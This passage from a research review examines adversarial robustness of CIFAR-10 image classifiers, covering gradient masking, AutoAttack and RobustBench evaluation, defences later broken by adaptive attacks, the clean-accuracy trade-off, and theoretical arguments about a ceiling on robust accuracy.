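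Adversarial training can also hide gradients if the attack used in training is weak. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that a network trained with the one-step FGSM attack classified 75.4% of clean images correctly, 94.2% after an FGSM attack and 1.5% after a ten-step PGD attack. The FGSM attack raised accuracy, so it was not finding the worst change.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded how this happens during training. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training images, while the network remained robust to FGSM. In a rerun that saved the network every 100 batches, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the 100 batches in which the collapse occurred. Before the collapse, the directions of the training attack and a ten-step PGD attack largely agreed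 (a cosine of 0.82). Afterwards they were unrelated (0.00), so the network was training on image changes that did not harm its accuracy.

A three-step PGD attack would not have revealed the collapse. Robust accuracy measured with that attack had risen to 86%, higher than for any network in the first table, when ten steps were enough to break the network. Pan attributes this to the network's scores, which had become so extreme that its loss was nearly flat around each image. An attack needs more than a few steps to cross that flat region.

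### AutoAttack and the leaderboard's rules

Before 2020, researchers usually chose and tuned the attacks on their own defences, and a badly tuned attack made a defence look stronger than it was. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack to remove that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under each attack.

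Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One increases the usual cross-entropy loss. The other increases a quantity called the difference of logits ratio,

$$-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If a network multiplies all its scores by 1,000, its cross-entropy gradient may vanish, but this ratio stays the same. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, so hiding the gradients doesn't stop it.

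Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published defences this way. Talluri notes that in all but one case they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, often by more than ten points.

RobustBench also restricts which defences it accepts. A network must have gradients with respect to the image that are generally nonzero, give the same answer every time for the same image, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. These rules exclude defences that mostly make attacks harder to run. They also exclude some legitimate methods, including randomised smoothing, whose guarantees don't depend on any attack.

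Because the set of attacks is fixed, a designer can build a defence that happens to resist those four but not others. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, each designed to target one particular defence.

### Defences that adaptive attacks have undone

MeanSparse shows why adaptive attacks are necessary. It adds a step after the activation functions of an adversarially trained network. The step replaces any feature value close to the feature's average with that average. The idea is that small variations contribute little to the correct answer but give an attacker something to exploit. But the step also creates flat regions where the gradient is zero, much like the brightness thresholds that MNIST networks learn.

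The attack that lowered MeanSparse's score uses a technique from the 2018 work on obfuscated gradients. The attacker runs the defended network unchanged but computes the gradient as if the troublesome step were smooth. RobustBench has results of this kind for MeanSparse on three networks, one of them for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The last row of the table shows an earlier defence that added a component based on differential equations. The attackers tested that defence by making changes that fooled the original network and trying them on the defended one.

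| Defence | Original network | Defended, AutoAttack | Defended, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 record network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation component (2021) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the network with the addition seemed more robust than the original network under AutoAttack but was less robust under the better attack. There is no good evidence that either addition helps.

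This also casts doubt on the ℓ2 record of 87.28%, which is an AutoAttack figure for MeanSparse. The ℓ∞ and CIFAR-100 figures fell by 2.2 to 3.1 points. A similar fall would put the ℓ2 figure at about 84% to 85%, below the 86.06% of Wu and colleagues' transformer.

The highest figure in the first table needs the same caution. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces the final layer of an existing network with one that compares each image's features with a typical example, or prototype, of each class. The prototypes depend partly on the other images in the same batch, grouped by the labels the original network predicts for them. The prediction for an image can therefore change depending on which other images are in its batch.

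Wang acknowledges that this hides gradients, and tests the defence with Square Attack and with attacks on two substitutes, the original network and a smoothed version of the new one. Robust accuracy is 76.4%, compared with 74.1% for the original network under the same test. That test is a little weaker than the leaderboard's, on which the original network scores 73.71%. MeanSparse's robust accuracy fell by about as much as this 2.3-point gain when someone else designed the attack, so the record isn't yet secure.

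Randomness in a defence causes larger errors in reported robust accuracy. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed the defence "Ensemble everything everywhere", which feeds the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from many of its layers. It seemed convincing partly because attacks on it produced changes that looked like the class the attacker was aiming for. Later that year a group that included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr showed that the noise and the way of combining predictions hid the gradients. Their adaptive attacks removed most of the defence's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

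Diffusion-based purification has had a similar history. It adds noise to each image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and then classifies the result. Talluri describes work from 2025 showing that earlier tests computed the gradients through the diffusion model incorrectly and tried too few random draws. When both mistakes were corrected, the measured robustness fell drastically, even when the defence took a majority vote over several runs.

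### Which figures are reliable?

The figures for ordinary adversarially trained networks have held up much better. For 11 of the networks on the leaderboard, the original developers ran AutoAttack together with another strong attack that targets several wrong classes in turn. The combination lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points, or 13 images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that BETA, an attack derived in a different way, matches AutoAttack on networks of this kind.

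But AutoAttack doesn't find every harmful change. Talluri cites an attack that did better on 16 of 20 defences. Some of the errors it exploits come from gradients in which one part of the loss far outweighs another. Even TRADES can hide gradients with badly chosen training settings.

So the 73.71% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network is probably close to its true accuracy under attack. The 74.97% for Wu and colleagues' network is also credible, because the network is a conventional transformer with no component that would obviously hide its gradients, but it has no independent result on the leaderboard. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the transformer's lead is small but probably real.

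Ford and colleagues' check with Gaussian noise is a quick way to spot defences that only hide gradients, since none of those they tested passed it. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) supports the reasoning behind this check with a different measurement. It runs PGD on a random sample of directions and uses the results to estimate how common harmful changes are around each image. Most of the defences that strong attacks had broken made harmful changes harder to find without reducing their number.

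The same study found that some of the progress, though real, is smaller than it looks. Many improvements on the leaderboard came from images that were already almost robust, where better training removed the few remaining harmful changes. Robust accuracy counts an image as a success only when no harmful changes remain, so removing 90% of them from an image doesn't improve the score if the other 10% are still there.

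### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than standard ones. Bunzel compared the 98 defended networks on the ℓ∞ leaderboard with standard networks chosen in several ways.

| Comparison | Networks compared | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard network (99.50%) | 98 | 12.01 points |
| Median standard network (98.90%) | 98 | 11.41 points |
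| Same or similar architecture | 96 | 7.59 points |
| Same architecture only | 41 | 7.92 points |

Comparing networks with similar architectures is the fairest way to measure how much accuracy is lost through robust training, because the best standard networks have different, more accurate architectures. The comparison is only approximate, because for 55 of the 96 networks Bunzel could find no standard result for the same architecture and used one for a related architecture. For Wide ResNet-70-16, for example, Bunzel used the 95.34% accuracy of the smaller Wide ResNet-40-8. If the larger network would do better than that after standard training, the true loss of accuracy is greater.

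The averages also include networks from 2018 onwards, so they describe today's best ones poorly. The ten most robust networks have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best standard network. One small network has a clean accuracy of only 44.73% because its designers trained it to be easy to certify.

At the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, 20 networks lose an average of 7.71 points of accuracy compared with the best standard network, and 3.50 compared with standard networks of similar architecture. This is consistent with the smaller budget, under which a network has to ignore less of the image.

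For a given network and training set, TRADES lets the designer trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy, within limits. Wu and colleagues tried five values of λ on their smaller transformer. Raising λ from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 94.4% and raised robust accuracy by only 0.1 points. Raising it to 6 lowered both.

Another option is to combine a robust network with a standard one. Two defences that do this have the highest clean accuracies on the ℓ∞ leaderboard, 95.23% and 95.19%. Their robust accuracies are 68.06% and 69.71%, respectively.

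More and better training images have helped more than either method, because they improve both clean and robust accuracy. Between the networks of 2017 and 2024, clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points and robust accuracy by almost 30. Wu and colleagues' transformer reaches a clean accuracy of 95.76%, close to the 96.0% that Bunzel gives for a standard Wide ResNet-28-10. Much of the loss of clean accuracy in early adversarially trained networks therefore came from too little data and too small a network, and robustness at this budget doesn't require it.

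## Is there a ceiling on robust accuracy?

The best CIFAR-10 networks still misclassify about a quarter of attacked test images. Larger networks and more training images may remove many of these errors, but some researchers argue that others are unavoidable. They cite the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, overlap between the classes, and attacked images that no longer match their labels.

### Small error sets in high dimensions

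In a space with many dimensions, a set that contains only 1% of the points can lie close to nearly all of them. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Ford and colleagues applied one example, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, to noisy copies of a single image. Impossibility theorems apply the same idea to the whole population of images. If a classifier errs on 1% of them and the population is concentrated, almost every image has an error nearby.

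Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, derived a limit on robustness for an artificial problem. The two classes are spheres in n = 500 dimensions with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. If a classifier labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. At 99% accuracy this is 0.10, a third of the gap between the spheres. The limit holds for any classifier, and trained networks came close to it. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

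The theorem limits only classifiers that make errors. A classifier that checks whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre is always right, and no perturbation smaller than 0.15 changes its answer. A small network with quadratic units learned a perfect boundary from 50 million examples. When trained on one million, it had an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ but still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method, which produces a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

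Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every concentrated space. In such a space, small changes to the inputs can make any classifier with a fixed error rate, such as 1%, wrong on nearly all of them. They left open whether real images are concentrated. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a related result for classes that take up enough of a high-dimensional sphere.

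### A theorem for generated images

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make a more specific assumption about images. They suppose that a generator turns a list z of d independent standard normal numbers into a picture, and that the generator is smooth, so that moving z by a distance t moves the picture by at most Lt. For any classifier that assigns no class to more than half of the pictures, they prove that

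$$\Pr\big[\text{a change of length at most } \eta \text{ alters the answer}\big]\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

With η = 2L, the right-hand side is 83%. The typical length of z is √d. If the pictures also typically have length √d, a change of 2L is small relative to them whenever L is much smaller than √d.

The theorem covers any change of answer, whether or not the new answer is wrong, so it applies even to perfect classifiers and to people. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people change their answers only after large changes to an image, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very large d.

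They also trained a generator on CIFAR-10 with d = 100 and estimated its smoothness. By that estimate, a change one-tenth as long as the image can alter any classifier's answer on at least a quarter of the images. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 30, so the change has a length of about 3, six times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. (It would be about 1.4 if the generator's pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they often do.) If the same smoothness holds over shorter distances, the version of the theorem for ten equal classes guarantees vulnerability for only about 5% to 10% of images at the usual budget. That would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%, above the 86% that the best transformer reaches in this norm.

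### Are real images concentrated?

Concentration doesn't force a low ceiling if even one possible error set grows slowly when an attacker expands it. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched for such sets among half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. Half-spaces grow the least under a Gaussian distribution, and the distance from an image to a half-space has an exact formula in every norm.

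Later work found a half-space that more than 93% of CIFAR-10 images stay outside, even when an attacker can perturb them within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had used more complicated sets and a heuristic search, and found about 82%. Concentration alone therefore can't explain why networks' robust accuracy stops at about 75%.

Gilmer and colleagues found an even larger gap on MNIST. They took the direction in which the digits vary most and selected the 1% of images at one end. The average distance from an image to this set is 6.59 in the ℓ2 norm. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Any theorem that uses only the error rate must also hold for the selected set, so it can't explain why the network's errors are so much closer.

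A network still might not be able to reach 93%. The half-space doesn't depend on the labels, and no sensible classifier would get exactly those images wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) makes this objection and concludes that standard concentration doesn't give a realistic limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly presents the sphere theorems as a warning about geometry, unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

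Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, consider every possible image of a given size, so they need no assumptions about natural images. For CIFAR-10's format, their formula implies that if a class contains no more than half of these images, changing at most 92 of the 3,072 values is enough to move 99% of the images in that class out of it. A change with an ℓ2 norm of 2.1 is enough for half of them.

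This theorem holds without exception, but it implies little about photographs. Almost all possible images look like random static, so "99% of the images in a class" can leave out every photograph ever taken. The ℓ2 length of the perturbation is also four times the usual limit, and the ℓ∞ bound is no smaller than the full range of a pixel value.

### Blurring the classes

Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun base their ceiling on labels instead, in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They point out that a robust classifier has to give every point in an image's neighbourhood the same label. This amounts to spreading each image evenly over every point within the budget, which blurs the distribution of each class. Even the best classifier must make mistakes where the blurred classes overlap.

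If a classifier is right everywhere within a test image's budget, it is also right at a random point within that budget. Blurring replaces each image with such a point, so the classifier's robust accuracy can't exceed its accuracy on the blurred images, which can't exceed one minus their Bayes error. Blurring never lowers the Bayes error, for the same reason that adding Gaussian noise doesn't.

On the synthetic Moons dataset, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 raises the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. The error rises more on Chan, a second synthetic dataset, from 5.39% to 9.66%, because Chan's original distribution has finer detail that the blur erases.

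Zhang and Sun get a lower ceiling by also counting as errors all the blurred images that lie too close to a different class. For CIFAR-10, this ceiling is 67.49% at a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. The best certified accuracy they cite for that budget is 62.84%, from 2023. The small gap could suggest that certified training has almost reached its limit.

However, the extra step counts the budget twice. Suppose each class consists of a single image, and the two images are 2.5ε apart. A boundary halfway between them is 1.25ε from each, so a classifier can be perfectly robust. After blurring, each image covers a stretch of ε on either side, and the two stretches don't touch. But Zhang and Sun's formula requires robustness at every point of these stretches, including points that have already moved by ε, and counts a quarter of the points as unavoidable errors. The result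 is not a valid ceiling, even when the class distributions are known exactly.

The class distributions of CIFAR-10 aren't known. Zhang and Sun estimated them with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each training image and adds the bumps together. With 5,000 images per class in 3,072 dimensions, the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on the width of the bumps. The two closest training images with different labels are 27 times the budget apart, so blurring the images themselves at this budget leaves the classes completely separate.

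### What the record networks show about the 67.49%

The MeanSparse network classified 75.28% of test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, and 73.10% under a better attack. Both figures are well above 67.49%. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the network's accuracy at 2/255 must be at least as high as at 8/255.

This doesn't strictly disprove the ceiling, because attacks can miss harmful changes and the network's true robust accuracy might be below 67.49%. But for the ceiling to hold, the attacks must have missed harmful changes on at least 561 test images, even though changes a quarter of the permitted size would have been enough. That is very unlikely, since extra attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks have usually found only about a dozen more errors.

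Certified accuracy tests robustness without relying on attacks. An ℓ2 radius of 0.43 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255. The fine-tuned classifier of Carlini and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 79.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5. Linear interpolation between these figures gives about 69% at 0.43. If that estimate is right, a network has already been proven to exceed the supposed ceiling.

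Overlap between classes may still limit robust accuracy. Some CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous even without an attack, so a correct calculation might give a ceiling below 100%. In *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, Zhang and Sun also prove that the ceiling rises when a classifier is allowed to be wrong on a small share of the possible changes to an image.

Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification*, calculate limits on accuracy that don't depend on the type of classifier. They assume that noise could make nearby inputs indistinguishable, and work out how much the possible labels for each input disagree. If K is the average disagreement, the best possible accuracy lies between 1 − K and 1 − K/2. Their examples include CIFAR-10, but the limits apply to an enlarged dataset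 they construct. The limits also change with the chosen noise threshold and measure of distance. The researchers therefore treat comparisons with real networks as only descriptive.

### The predicted plateau

The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues levels off near 90% robust accuracy if the synthetic images are perfect in quality and unlimited in number. With the best image generator they used, it levels off at about 84%.

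They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors current in 2024. Their own record network needed a little over 10²¹. But most of the predicted gain comes much earlier, since 10²⁵ operations would give about 86% robust accuracy with perfect synthetic images. The last few points require so much more computation because the curve is almost flat there, which also makes the 10³⁰ estimate very sensitive to small errors in the fit.

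The height of the plateau is uncertain too. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second equation, in which the loss levels off at 0.52 instead of 0.48, and this would lower the plateau to about 87% accuracy. Both accuracy estimates also rely on the straight line that converts loss to accuracy, and the best network's loss was about 0.70, far above both 0.48 and 0.52.

All the networks used in the fit were Wide ResNets trained with much the same method. The 2025 transformer of Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. For a network of its size trained on as many images, the equation predicts only about 73%, even under 40-step PGD, a weaker attack. The plateau is therefore best read as a forecast for Wide ResNets trained in a similar way, rather than a limit on all classifiers.

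### What people see in attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether the missing 10% had a simple explanation. AutoAttack had fooled their record network on 2,629 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then classified the originals.

On average, people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images that the network got wrong. Assuming they would also have been right on the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4 correctly labelled 44% of the images that the network got wrong, which gives 85.31% by the same calculation.

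Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had apparently changed the image into a recognisable object of the wrong class. The rest were too unclear to identify.

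The study is too small to establish a ceiling on robust accuracy. All three people tested had worked on the project, and they saw the attacked images before the originals, which may have helped them with the originals. They were not tested on the other 7,371 images. They also made mistakes on the originals. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so they classified about 85% of the originals correctly if the 25% is a relative drop, or 89% if it is in percentage points. Of the average person's roughly 950 errors on attacked images, between 300 and 400 would probably have happened without the attack. The attack then accounts for errors on about 6% of the full test set.

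AutoAttack optimized every change to fool the network, so the 90% doesn't show how well people would do under an attack aimed at them. Changes aimed at human vision might cause more errors. Attacking a different network would also have produced different images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on standard ones, so the share of invalid images may grow as networks improve.

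Invalid images don't strictly limit the benchmark score either, because the benchmark counts the original label as correct whatever the attacked image looks like. A network could score above 90% by keeping that label on images that people now label differently, although this would hardly make it better at vision. The human study therefore suggests a limit only for classifiers that agree with people.

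It also shows that the network is still well below that limit. People could still recognise 1,902 of the 2,629 images that fooled the network. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images from the test, the network's accuracy rose only from 73.71% to 79.49%.

### A robust classifier for the images we have

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues made the main case against a ceiling in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They measured the distances between images of different classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other datasets, and found they were more than twice the usual perturbation budgets. A classifier that is both accurate and robust therefore exists for those images.

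One such classifier gives each input the label of the nearest image in the dataset. Suppose an attacker moves an image by at most ε, and every image of another class is more than 2ε from the original. The altered image is still within ε of the original and more than ε from every image of another class, so its label stays the same. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes is 0.212, so no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.106, or about 27/255, changes the label of a training image.

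Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information, so some images could belong to more than one class. A finite dataset may not show this, because it rarely contains two nearly identical images with different labels. So even if the training images are well separated, a robust classifier may not exist for new ones.

A model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, shows why. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the correct class (+1 or −1) with probability p, say 95%. It also has thousands of weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η times the class and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny. Any one weak feature is almost useless, but together they can identify the class more than 99% of the time.

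An attacker who moves every value by 2η makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature barely changes. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ then has

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p = 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can't exceed 19% robust accuracy, however much data it learns from. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

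Yet a training set from this model would pass the separation test. With 3,071 weak features, η only has to be about 0.042 for 99% accuracy, so the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.084. Among 50,000 examples, the closest two from different classes would still be more than 3 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, because the random parts of their features differ. The nearest-example classifier would be perfectly robust on the training set but would fail on new examples. The distances in CIFAR-10 therefore rule out a ceiling for its existing images, but not for the wider population of photographs.

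### Why training may not find it

Even if a robust classifier exists for new images too, learning it can take more examples than learning one that is only accurate. Schmidt and colleagues showed how this happens for classes with Gaussian noise. Suppose one class has a pattern of 3,072 values, each +1 or −1, and the other class has the negative of that pattern. Each example is its class's pattern plus Gaussian noise with σ = 4, and an attacker can change each value by up to 0.5. A classifier that uses the true pattern is almost always right, even under attack.

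A learner has to estimate the pattern by reversing the sign of the examples from the second class and then averaging all the examples. With a single example, its clean accuracy is already about 99.96%, because the noise in the estimate is unrelated to the noise in a new image and mostly cancels. Its accuracy under attack is only about 1.5%, because the estimate has large random weights in all 3,072 places and the attacker can exploit every one. Averaging more examples shrinks these weights, and robust accuracy rises to about 18% with two examples, 88% with five and 99.8% with ten.

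Every learning method needs this extra data, and the amount grows roughly like √n. Because the obstacle is a shortage of data rather than a ceiling, robust accuracy should keep rising as training sets grow, as it has on CIFAR-10 with synthetic images. The extra examples don't necessarily need labels. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove for a similar model that a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √n can close the gap between clean and robust learning.

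They also tested whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more than necessary. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and identified the training images whose predicted class an attacker could change with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the attacks on these images during training had almost no effect on the network's robustness, and weakening them by a suitable amount improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust. So part of the lost accuracy came from attacking images near the decision boundary too strongly, which a change in training can correct.
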